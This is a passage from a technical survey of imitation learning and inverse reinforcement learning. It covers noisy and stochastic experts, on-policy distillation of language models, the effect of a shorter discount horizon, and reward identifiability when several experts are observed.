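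Comparing action probabilities state by state would not give this result, because with |A| actions their error shrinks only as √(|A|/N). The proof in the *Supplement for "Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning"* imagines instead that the expert makes its random choices in advance:

1. For every state and time step, the expert has an endless list of actions, each one a random draw from its policy. Whenever a demonstration reaches that state at that step, the expert uses the next action on the list.
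2. A policy that always plays the first action on each list earns as much as the expert on average.
3. A policy that plays the first recorded action, or a random one if there is no record, earns as much as MIMIC-EMP on average.
4. These two policies can differ only in runs that reach an unrecorded state. The average chance of such a run is at most |S|H ln(N)/N, and it costs at most H.

Both results are correct, since one limits the average over datasets and the other describes what can happen with a single dataset. Foster and colleagues consider the faster average rate a peculiarity of small, finite sets of states and doubt that it extends to general policy classes. The slower rate is more relevant to someone who collects one dataset and trains one policy, because they can't average over the datasets they might have collected.

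### Rounded actions

The slow rate also applies when a robot's commands are rounded to a finite list. The lower bound Cao and Xie proved for deterministic experts, of order H(1/n + ε_q), becomes H(1/√n + ε_q) for stochastic ones, where ε_q is again the largest rounding error. Ignoring constants, if ε_q is 0.01, the sampling error matches the rounding error after about 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert and about 10,000 from a stochastic one.

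Randomness can help an expert qualify for Cao and Xie's guarantees for cloning, which require policies that change smoothly from one state to the next. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its commands can meet this requirement because its action probabilities in two nearby states overlap almost completely, even after any kind of rounding. Whether a deterministic policy meets it depends on the method of rounding.

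### Errors the learner should not copy

So far the learner has tried to reproduce the expert's randomness. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert whose errors the learner should leave out. At each step, this noisy expert's action probabilities are

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η)π*(a | s) + ην(a | s),

where π* is the policy the expert intends to follow, η is the error rate, and ν gives the probability of each action when an error occurs. The learner observes only π_η, but it has to do as well as π* would.

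If the learner knows η and ν, it can correct for the noise by choosing the policy whose noisy version makes the recorded runs most probable. This works with enough data, but it can take about (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many demonstrations as a clean expert would require. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 2.8 for 1% errors, roughly 190 for 5% and nearly eight billion for 20%. The growth becomes serious once η exceeds about 1/H, when a typical run contains at least one error.

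Their example is a chain of states. In every state before the last, one action leads to the next state and any other leads to a trap for the rest of the run. Two candidate experts intend the same actions everywhere except in the last state. With 100 states and a 5% chance of error in each, the noisy expert reaches the last state in 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, of runs, so the learner needs about 160 demonstrations to see it once. The expert's intended policy, without errors, would reach that state in every run, so a learner that guesses the wrong action there would differ from that policy every time.

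Replacing every recorded error with the intended action afterwards would not solve this problem, because 99.4% of the demonstrations would still end in the trap. Sriraman and colleagues proved that no offline method can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case.

### Asking a noisy expert for labels

If the learner chooses the actions and the noisy expert only labels the states, an error affects one label instead of the rest of the run. Both candidates in the chain agree on the first 99 actions, so the learner can walk to the last state in every run and ask for a label there. In that state, half of all errors still produce the intended action, so the label is right 97.5% of the time.

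DAgger collects labels in the same way to cover the learner's mistakes, whereas the purpose here is to avoid the states that the expert's mistakes lead to.

Sriraman and colleagues compare the noisy expert's labels in the learner's states with the labels that a noisy version of the learner's policy would give there. They prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the intended policy's runs is at most about (1 − η)⁻² times the corresponding distance between these labels. With 5% errors (η = 0.05), this factor is about 1.1. The offline factor also includes (1 − η)⁻², but multiplies it by another 1/(1 − η) for every step of the run.

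This result assumes that if a policy ever takes an action in some state, errors don't produce that action there far more often than the policies do. All deterministic experts meet this condition. If an expert intends an action once in 1,000 visits to a state while errors produce it 25 times, the intended uses are hard to detect among the accidental ones. Without the condition, the bound contains an extra factor of √H and depends on the square root of the label distance, so an expert that is both random and error-prone can be especially hard to copy.

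Their algorithm is called NAIL, for Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning:

1. The program gives every policy in the class the same weight.
2. The learner performs one run with the weighted mixture of policies.
3. The noisy expert labels every state in that run.
4. The program multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy's noisy version gives to those labels, raised to the power 1/H, and rescales the weights.
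5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for n rounds, after which the program returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

The average squared Hellinger distance from the intended policy's runs is then at most of order H√(ln|Π|/n)/(1 − η), so the number of rounds needed grows at most as H² instead of exponentially. For moderate noise, this is no improvement on the offline guarantee, because at H = 100, H² is 10,000, far more than 190. At 5% errors, it becomes better only once runs reach a few hundred steps. The H² may be avoidable, since the corresponding lower limit grows only as H. A variant that tests every candidate policy separately removes the dependence on H when the condition on errors holds, but its data requirement grows with the number of policies rather than its logarithm.

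### Tests with language models

In on-policy distillation, one language model, the student, writes text, and another, the teacher, trains it by labeling or scoring each token. The standard student picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. The analysis by Sriraman and colleagues suggests that the student should instead write during training as it will in use, which in their tests meant always choosing its most probable token. They tested this change with ordinary gradient training, without the weights in the algorithm above. They tried both the standard method and the changed one in a forward version, where the student learns to predict tokens that the teacher samples, and a reverse version, where the teacher scores tokens that the student samples.

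The first task was to add 31 numbers from 0 to 6 and give the remainder after division by 7, writing down the running total at each step. In the noisy condition, the teacher replaced a total with a random digit 20% of the time, and everything it wrote after its first wrong total was random. Only about 3 in 1,000 of its demonstrations had no errors. Both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning and both versions of standard distillation failed to learn the task from 3 million prompts. Without noise, fine-tuning learned fastest, as the theory for clean experts suggests.

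These rules put standard distillation at a disadvantage because the teacher's labels also became random after any mistake in the student's text, so one unlucky token could make the rest of the feedback useless. Even with η = 0, the forward version of standard distillation stayed near chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a student should avoid random detours when its teacher can't judge what follows them, but less evidence about teachers that can. Sriraman and colleagues describe this noise as a worst case. They also found that mild noise sometimes helped fine-tuning, perhaps because it adds states off the usual path, as deliberate disturbances do for robots.

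The second task was GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 270 million. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4, the noisy condition. The student initially solved 9%. With the teacher at temperature 1, every online method beat fine-tuning, and the two forward versions reached about 40%. The student's smaller size may explain part of the online methods' advantage, since a poor fit between learner and expert also favours them.

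With the noisy teacher, fine-tuning and both versions of standard distillation ended with scores at or near zero. NAIL still improved on the student's starting score, though only in its reverse version according to the paper's main text, and in both versions according to the appendix. A teacher that never solves a problem can still be useful because a higher temperature flattens its probabilities without changing their order. A student that matched those probabilities and then always chose the most probable token would write the same text as the teacher would if it did the same.

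### Unknown noise

A learner that doesn't know η and ν faces the same problem as with the 950 and 50 recordings. It may be that the expert always intends to go but slips 5% of the time, or that it sometimes intends to turn and slips less often. Both explanations predict the same labels, so the learner can't tell them apart by collecting more data.

Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the expert is deterministic and that its errors are not too concentrated. They require α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the error rate and ρ is an upper limit on any single action's share of the errors in a state. The intended action is then always the most likely label. This allows a high error rate if the errors are spread out. For example, with α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the intended action appears at least 20% of the time and any other action at most 8%.

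The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, gives each policy more weight for every label it matches and chooses actions by weighted vote. It needs a number of rounds proportional to ln|Π|/(1 − α(1 + ρ))², regardless of episode length. For error rates of up to 5%, noise increases this number by a factor of at most about 1.2, even if nearly all errors produce the same action. For deterministic experts, this guarantee is much stronger than NAIL's, even though the learner knows less about the noise.

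### Errors that depend on the state

The mixture model lets the kind of error vary between states but keeps the error rate η the same everywhere, whereas people make more mistakes in some situations than in others. For example, an expert that has misremembered the doors in the side room would mislabel that state every time. Sriraman and colleagues leave to future work errors that cluster at pivotal steps or affect a whole run.

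A constant error rate also means that the expert labels the learner's states as reliably as its own. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found that this can fail for language models. For each of 500 mathematics questions, the study took one correct and one incorrect solution by a small student model and checked whether a teacher's scores would encourage the correct final answer and discourage the incorrect one. The scores did the opposite 31% of the time for a teacher with 4 billion parameters, 35% for one with 30 billion and 51% for one with 235 billion. The largest teacher's scores discouraged 98% of the correct answers and 97% of the incorrect ones. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the growing difference between the student's text and what the teacher would have written. A low score for a correct answer may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording rather than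 a mathematical mistake.

The students improved even when trained only on solutions with misleading scores. Their results on a competition mathematics benchmark were similar whether they trained on those solutions, the others, or all of them. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied the same fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probabilities. This worked about as well as standard distillation, which suggests that much of the benefit can come from making the student less random.

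That could account for some of the gains on GSM-8K, where Sriraman and colleagues did not include a comparison without a teacher. It is a less plausible explanation for their addition task, because a student that can't yet add would not learn to by becoming more confident in its own answers.

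## The case for planning less far ahead than the expert did

A learner that infers a reward also has to choose a discount factor γ. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue that a γ lower than the expert's is better when demonstrations are scarce. In their tests, learners that used a lower γ, both to infer the reward and to plan with it, chose the expert's action in more states. Their argument is about behaviour, and the same choices can imply different preferences at a different γ, so the learner's actions can improve while its estimate of the expert's preferences gets worse.

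### Planning with unreliable estimates

The idea comes from planning problems in which the planner knows the reward but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. A prediction about the distant future combines many of these estimates, so their errors add up. A lower γ gives such predictions less weight.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. The planner estimated each task from between 5 and 50 recorded ten-step runs, and the researchers scored its policy in the real task at γ = 0.99. Planning with a lower γ could give a better score, and the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data. Policies planned at a high γ did very well in the estimated task but worse in the real one, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

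They explain this by counting the policies that could be optimal for a fixed reward under some choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the future doesn't matter, so the only optimal policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). The count never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a task of this size. A planner with a low γ has fewer policies to choose from, and so less opportunity to fit chance patterns in the data.

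### A bound with two terms

Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IRL. Their learner knows the transition probabilities but not the reward, and it has N recorded state-action pairs from a deterministic expert. If γ₀ is the expert's discount factor and γ ≤ γ₀ the learner's, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

2R_max/(1−γ)² × √(ln(|S||Π_γ|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ)).

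The loss is the largest gap in any state between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the learner's, measured with the expert's reward and γ₀. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ for some reward in a given class.

The first term, which represents overfitting, shrinks with more data. It grows with γ because a planner that looks further ahead adds up more errors in its reward and, according to the theorem, has more policies to choose from. The second term represents short-sightedness and disappears when γ = γ₀. It equals R_max times the difference between the two planning horizons, 1/(1−γ₀) − 1/(1−γ). Since the first term rises with γ and the second falls, their sum can be smallest at an intermediate value of γ.

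The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ in a real task. With R_max = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 100, and at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 100 − 10 = 90. The term is this large because the bound must also hold for tasks in which nearly all the reward comes late. In many tasks the loss from a short horizon is smaller, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit it.

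The first term is no tighter. A task with 100 states and 9 actions has 9¹⁰⁰ policies. If all of them are counted as possible and δ = 0.05, the bound with 10,000 recorded pairs is lowest at a γ of about 0.57, where it still permits a loss of 98.8 out of 100. It would take about 18 million pairs for the bound to be lowest at the expert's own γ.

### Does the proof support the explanation?

The theorem relies on |Π_γ| growing with γ from a single policy at γ = 0, but Π₀ contains every deterministic policy. Xu and colleagues require every reward in their class to have a unique best immediate action in each state, though that action can differ between rewards. For any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for its actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at γ = 0.

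The count is 1 only if the best immediate action in each state is fixed in advance. That assumption makes sense for a planner that knows the reward, but an IRL learner doesn't know it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had warned that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ.

If |Π_γ| stays constant, the first term still grows with 1/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) is sound because it comes from adding up reward errors over the planning horizon. The other comes from a limit on how much worse an alternative can be than the expert's action. The paper first derives this limit as R_max/(1−γ₀), using the expert's discount factor, but later replaces it with the smaller R_max/(1−γ). If γ₀ is restored and |Π_γ| is constant, the bound is linear in the learner's planning horizon, so it is lowest at γ = 0 or γ = γ₀ and gives no reason to choose an intermediate value.

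The proof's measure of error in the reward also has a problem. It estimates the expert's policy as the most frequent recorded action in each state, and it counts an error only if this estimate contains an action the expert would not take. A deterministic expert's data never contain such an action, so the measured error is zero even if the data cover only one state.

This happens because the proof is about whether some reward that fits the data is close to the true one. In the corridor task, the true reward fits at the expert's γ, but so does the reward with the doors swapped, and the learner may pick either. At γ = 0.5 the true reward doesn't fit, because going would be worth 0.19 and taking would be worth 1.

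The role of N is also unclear. The error bound derived in an appendix grows with √N, while the one in the theorem shrinks as 1/√N. The paper says errors beyond the growing bound become less likely with more data, but for a fixed δ that bound still grows.

Finally, the proof assumes that each recorded state is an independent draw, with all states equally likely. In the five-state corridor task, ten such draws would include the side room 89% of the time, but the expert's runs never include it. The theorem therefore doesn't model covariate shift, although its loss covers every state. It is better to treat the formula as a conjecture and judge the proposal by its experiments.

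### Tests on small grids

Xu and colleagues used four kinds of task, with ten random instances of each. The agent had nine actions in every state, and its moves were random 10% of the time.

| Task | Grid | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | +1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | +1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | +3 or +1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its colour |
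| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | +1 near objects of both colours, −1 near the second colour only |

They adapted two algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and maximum-entropy IRL. For the first, the expert's discount factor was 0.99. The program drew 20 candidate discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99 and chose among them by cross-validation. For each candidate, it learned a reward from 80% of the recorded pairs, planned with that reward, and counted mistakes on the remaining 20%. It kept the one with the fewest mistakes.

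With few demonstrations, the error curves were generally U-shaped. As γ rose, the learner disagreed with the expert in fewer states until γ reached its best value, then errors rose sharply. The chosen γ had to be lower than the expert's 0.99 because all the candidates were, but it also gave fewer errors than 0.99 in all four tasks. Choosing γ by cross-validation worked almost as well as using an oracle that could check the learner's action in every state.

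The best γ first fell and then rose as data increased. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very little data needs a long horizon to work out what to do in the many states it hasn't seen. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting becomes the main concern, and with plenty it matters less. This explanation is plausible, but the bound doesn't predict the initial fall. With |Π_γ| constant, the γ that minimises the bound can only rise with N.

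Several features of the tests favour short horizons. The nearest of four goals in a 10 × 10 grid is usually a few steps away, so planning only 10 or 20 steps ahead loses little. A task with one distant goal would be a harder test. On average, fewer than one of the 20 candidate discount factors fell between 0.95 and 0.99, so the tests also covered few planning horizons between 20 and 100 steps.

The linear-programming method may also have done worse at high γ because it valued states inconsistently, a separate problem from overfitting. While learning the reward, the program counted only the immediate reward of each unrecorded state, whereas the planner later included the rewards that followed. This inconsistency hardly matters at a low γ but can be large at 0.99.

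When data were plentiful, the same method made few errors at low γ. At γ = 0 its reward only has to make the state after the expert's action better than the states after the alternatives, so the method is close to copying the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues make the same comparison and note that cloning can beat IRL when there are enough demonstrations. With that much data, the advantage of a low γ is little evidence that the reward would be useful in a new state.

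The maximum-entropy tests used no discounting. The expert's horizon was 20 steps, and the learner's was 20 or fewer. For each learner horizon, the researchers collected new demonstrations from random starting states, keeping the total number of recorded states fixed. With 100 recorded states, a horizon of 20 would give five starting points and a horizon of 5 would give twenty. Learners with shorter horizons therefore had demonstrations from more parts of the grid, which could explain some of their advantage. Someone with a fixed set of recordings can't get this extra coverage by shortening the horizon. The researchers considered cutting long recordings into short ones, but decided against it because it would slightly underestimate how often the expert reaches the last states of a run.

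The score in all these tests was the number of states in which the learner chose a different action from the expert. Differing from the expert between two nearly equal routes counts as much as making a disastrous turn, so the results don't show how much reward a lower γ gained.

### Uneven data

A lower γ may help less when the data come from an expert's own runs, which cover states much less evenly than random starts do. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined how well a learner estimates the value of a given policy from 400 recorded steps. Lowering γ helped more when those steps were spread almost evenly over the states. It also helped more in tasks where the agent moves slowly between parts of the state space, because a small sample then represents the whole space poorly.

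*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers an explanation for planners that estimate the transitions. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 leads to the same policy as keeping 0.99 and adding, at every step, a 9% chance of jumping to a random state whatever the agent does. One can get the same effect by adding imaginary observations to the data, in which each action leads to every state equally often. For this change in γ, their number is

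(0.99 − 0.9)/0.9 = 0.1

times the number of real observations. An action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 gets only one.

This is backwards, because the estimates that need the least correction get the most. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, also call this an unintended consequence. With demonstrations, most of the imaginary observations would fall along the expert's usual path, and the states beside it would get very few. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* predicts that a prior whose strength can vary between states and actions will work better on uneven data.

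### Offline imitation with a lower discount factor

This matters most for offline learners that have to estimate the dynamics. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies a learner with a single expert run and a larger dataset of mixed quality. The learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state and action, and uses the larger dataset to estimate where actions lead.

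They bound the difference in return between learner and expert by

2R_max/(1−γ) × [(γ₀ − γ)/(1−γ₀) + γε_P/(1−γ) + ε_π/(1−γ)].

Here γ₀ is the discount factor used for scoring, and γ is the one used for training. The term ε_P is the error in the estimated transitions, and ε_π is the remaining difference between the two policies. With R_max = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the factor on ε_P from 19,800 to 180. But the first part of the bound rises from 0 to 180, which is more than the highest possible return of 100. Like the IRL bound, this bound shows a trade-off but doesn't identify the best γ.

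In practice, lowering γ only hurt performance at first. Two existing algorithms, DemoDICE and SMODICE, got steadily worse on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, as Ahn and colleagues reduced γ. This happened because the algorithms try to match discounted visit frequencies, in which a state at step t has weight γᵗ, but learn the expert's frequencies from a dataset that counts every step equally. The difference is small at γ = 0.99 with long recordings. At γ = 0.6, the tenth step after the start should have only 0.6% of the starting state's weight, but the dataset weights them equally.

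A three-state example shows the effect on the policy. An expert chooses one of two routes to a final state, taking the longer one 60% of the time, and each recording stops after three steps. An algorithm with this mismatch recovers the 60% only if γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9 it would take the longer route about 86% of the time. A high γ also causes errors here because the recordings are so short, and discounted frequencies include the time spent in the final state after the recording ends.

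One fix is to weight each recorded step by γᵗ, but at a low γ this gives almost no weight to anything after the first few steps. Ahn and colleagues instead start the learner's simulated runs from points throughout the recordings, chosen with probabilities that make the discounted visits add up to an even count over time steps. This method, which they call inverse geometric initial state sampling (IGI), makes the dataset's equal weighting correct, so the algorithm can use all the data.

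The repair also depended on which states the learner practised in. The exact version drew its starting points only from the single expert run, so the learner got little practice in other states and did poorly. Drawing starting points from the whole dataset worked much better, even though it matches the frequencies only approximately.

With hundreds of recorded runs, IGI performed about equally well at every γ from 0.6 to 0.99, because the dynamics estimates were already good enough that lowering γ helped little. The researchers then reduced the larger dataset to 40 expert runs and 80 random ones. The best γ was now below 0.99 on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not on HalfCheetah. Ahn and colleagues attribute this exception to HalfCheetah's stable learning even without regularisation. Each result is an average of only three training runs. The researchers found a clearer pattern in small random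 tasks, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. In these tasks, a lower γ could improve performance, and high values did better as the amount of additional data increased.

### Shorter horizons that save computation

A short horizon also makes planning cheaper, which can be a reason to use one even if it doesn't improve the result. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called RHIRL for simulated robots. At each step of a run, the program does the following:

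1. It samples many sequences of K actions from the current state and simulates where they lead.
2. It gives more weight to sequences with a low cost under the current estimate of the expert's cost function (a reward with its sign reversed).
3. It compares the resulting states with the next K steps of the expert's demonstrations and adjusts the cost function to bring them closer.
4. It carries out the first action of the weighted average sequence and repeats the process from the next state.

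If these short sequences match the expert's closely enough at every step, the difference between the states the learner and the expert visit grows at most linearly with the length of the run. DAgger has a similar guarantee but requires the expert to keep answering queries, while RHIRL requires a simulator that it can reset to any state along the way.

On Hopper, with runs of 1,000 steps, the researchers compared three horizons. With K = 5, the score rose quickly but levelled off at about 1,100. With K = 20, it reached 3,072 and had passed 3,000 after fewer than a million simulated steps. With K = 100, it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million steps to settle above 3,000. A horizon of 20 therefore scored almost as well as 100 with far less simulation, but there was no sign that looking less far ahead improved the final policy.

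RHIRL's advantage over other methods was clearest when random disturbances altered the expert's actions. At the highest noise level on Hopper, it achieved 96% of the expert's return, compared with 43% for f-IRL, the strongest alternative. Without noise, the two were about equal. Xu, Gao and Hsu attribute the difference to RHIRL's explicit model of the noise, so this result isn't evidence for a short horizon either.

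### Route planning in Google Maps

The Google Maps system that Rawat and Rust describe also has a horizon setting, though with a different meaning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) introduces Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). The road network has about 200 million states, and the task has no discounting. RHIP models drivers as choosing at random for the first H steps, with better routes more likely, and then as following the single best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find with little computation.

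Rewards after step H still count in full. A driver's choice at the first junction depends on the whole trip, and H determines only how the program models the rest of the trip. Several older methods are special cases of this approach. The table shows how often each method's best route exactly matched the driver's in nine test cities, using the same type of reward model.

| Method | H | Cars | Two-wheelers |
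|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | Adjustable | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

In a separate comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The gain in accuracy was small, however. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports gains of 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers over the next-best IRL method, and calls them significant at a threshold of 0.122, which is looser than the customary 0.05.

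The much larger improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers are relative to a hand-tuned system that combined travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Most of that improvement has little to do with H. With a simple linear reward, RHIP matched 45.5% of car routes in the test cities. Replacing this reward with a neural network plus a separate adjustable reward for every road segment raised the figure to 50.3%. The segment rewards could also correct map errors, such as a road in Nottingham marked private because of a gate that is never closed.

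The researchers suggest that H = 10 works well because drivers may weigh many possible routes over the next stretch of road and rely on a rough plan for the rest. If they are right, H = 10 helps because it matches how far ahead drivers compare routes. That is a reason to model the expert's planning more accurately rather than to plan less far ahead than the expert did.

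## How a wrong discount factor changes the inferred reward

An expert values a late reward according to the reward's size and the discount factor γ. A learner observes only the expert's choices, so if it assumes the wrong γ, it infers the wrong reward to compensate.

If taking gives a reward of 1, the choices of the Boltzmann-rational expert with a temperature of 0.05 imply that going is worth 1.0935. The prize comes three steps after the choice, so its inferred reward is 1.0935/γ³. This is 1.5 at the expert's true γ of 0.9, but about 8.75 if the learner assumes a γ of 0.5.

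| Assumed γ | Inferred prize | Inferred reward for the better door | Value of the prize one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 1.80 | 4.37 |
| 0.8 | 2.14 | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 (true) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

All four rows fit the demonstrations equally well, because they give the same values to going, taking and turning. They also predict the same action from the expert if someone bricked up the corridor, since taking would still be worth 1 and turning 0.9.

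The rows can give different choices when the delays change. Suppose someone moves the prize to one step after the choice and raises the immediate reward to 2. The expert takes the 2, because the discounted prize is worth only 1.35. A planner with γ = 0.5 and a prize of 8.75 waits for the prize, as does a planner built on any assumed γ below about 0.74. Conversely, if the original corridor were one step longer and the immediate reward were 0.9, the expert would go for the prize, because its discounted value would be 0.98. The planner with γ = 0.5 would value the prize at 0.55 and take the immediate reward.

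### Why a tiny error can matter

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that if a learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor γ, it can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one in STARC distance. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart, so the inferred reward may be no closer to the true one than an unrelated reward would be. The result holds for the three usual models of an expert (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy) in every environment where actions affect the next state.

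The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the learner assumes γ₁, and someone later plans with the inferred reward at γ₂. At γ₁, the learner can add γ₁Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to its reward without changing any prediction. This addition equals

[γ₂Φ(next state) − Φ(state)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next state).

The part in square brackets does not change which policies are optimal at γ₂. The rest is an extra reward for reaching states with a high or low Φ, depending on the sign of γ₁ − γ₂. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can outweigh everything else even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal.

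Suppose the learner in the corridor task assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, and let the potential Φ be −100 in the side room and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is −89 for turning and about 101 for the better door. At γ = 0.89, turning is worth 0.9 with or without shaping, so the shaped reward fits the demonstrations as well as the unshaped one. But at the expert's true γ of 0.9, the shaped reward makes turning worth 1.91 and going worth only 1.13. A planner that used this reward with the correct γ would turn every time.

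With Φ = +100, turning would be worth about −0.09 instead. In general, adding a large enough multiple of the shaping term makes that term dominate the ranking of policies at γ₂, and subtracting the same multiple nearly reverses the ranking. Both resulting rewards are consistent with the demonstrations. Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are a distance of 1 apart, so the true reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of the two.

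A wrong temperature only rescales the differences in value, whereas a wrong γ changes the value of late rewards relative to early ones.

### What restricting the rewards can do

Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem may not hold if the learner considers only some reward functions. They define robustness by the worst case, so a single badly matched pair of rewards is enough to violate it. If the true reward is probably simple, a learner that also looks for simple rewards may never consider one that gives −89 for turning and 101 behind a door.

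The calculation of the prize already used such a restriction. It fixed every reward except those for the prize and the doors, which rules out shaping. Under this restriction, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 raises the inferred prize only from 1.5 to 1.55.

The error grows with the delay. For a single reward d steps away, the learner's estimate is the true reward multiplied by (true γ/assumed γ)^d. If the expert's γ is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, the estimate is 3% too large for a reward three steps away and 2.8 times the true size for one 100 steps away.

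The restriction also has to be true of the expert's actual reward. If the expert enjoys walking down the corridor, a learner that fixes the reward for walking at zero will attribute that enjoyment to the prize.

### Watching experts with different discount factors

One expert's choices can't show whether the side room is attractive because of a reward for turning or because of a reward behind the better door. A second expert with the same reward but a different γ can help. Suppose the learner knows that the two experts have γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, and infers from their choices that turning is worth 0.9 to the first and 0.5 to the second. If u is the reward for turning and a is the reward behind the better door, then

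u + 0.9a = 0.9 and u + 0.5a = 0.5.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4a = 0.4, so a = 1 and u = 0. The first equation alone would also allow u = −89.1 and a = 100.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result for experts that value randomness in their choices. Their earlier theorem, which writes the reward in terms of an expert's action probabilities and an unknown value for each state, gives one expression for each expert. Since both experts have the same reward, the two expressions are equal, and for every state s and action a

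λ ln(π₁(a | s)/π₂(a | s)) = γ₁E[v₁(next state)] − γ₂E[v₂(next state)] − v₁(s) + v₂(s).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, λ is the weight on randomness, v₁ and v₂ are the experts' values, and E averages over the states that action a can lead to. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. If the equations determine either expert's values up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

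Whether two experts that differ only in γ determine the reward depends on the environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test. It subtracts each other action's matrix of transition probabilities from the first action's and stacks the differences. With n states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n − 1. Equivalently, any function of the state whose expected value at the next step never depends on the action must be constant.

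The two discount factors don't appear in the test, so any difference between them is enough in principle, but a small difference magnifies estimation errors. In the side room, the learner finds a by dividing by the difference between the two discount factors. If its estimate of the difference in the value of turning is off by 0.01, its estimate of a is off by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning about estimated policies and transitions.

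In their numerical test, they gave the learner exact policies for a random task with 10 states and 5 actions. From one expert with γ = 0.95, the learner found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. With a second expert at γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 states by changing only γ.

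### Tasks where two experts are not enough

The corridor task fails the rank test because the expert has no choices inside the corridor. That route has four unknown rewards, one for going and one for each of the three steps, but two experts give only two equations.

For example, suppose that going gives a reward of −9, the first step of the corridor gives 28, the second gives −20 and the third gives 1.5 as usual. The first three rewards cancel at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.5, so neither expert's choices would reveal them. But at γ = 0.7 they add 0.8 to the value of going, so a third expert with that γ would go under this reward but take under the true one.

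Rolland and colleagues found a condition under which every reward that fits two experts with different discount factors also predicts the right policy at any third γ in the same environment. The condition is that at least one action gives the same result whether the agent takes it before or after any other action. Standing still is one such action, if it is available in every state. The condition isn't necessary, since the prediction also worked on a grid where the edges violate it.

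Some rewards remain unknown however many experts the learner watches. Rolland and colleagues proved this for tasks with exogenous variables, which change regardless of what the agent does. An expert can't influence whether it rains, so its choices don't reveal whether it likes rain. This matters much less for predicting the expert's actions than for learning its preferences. On a grid with changing winds, watching four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to find the best policy under new patterns, although the reward remained undetermined.

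Knowing the form of the reward can fill this gap. In a model of a company's investment decisions, exogenous changes in productivity made it impossible to identify the reward without assuming its form. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing the company under two levels of productivity risk was enough to determine all three weights exactly.

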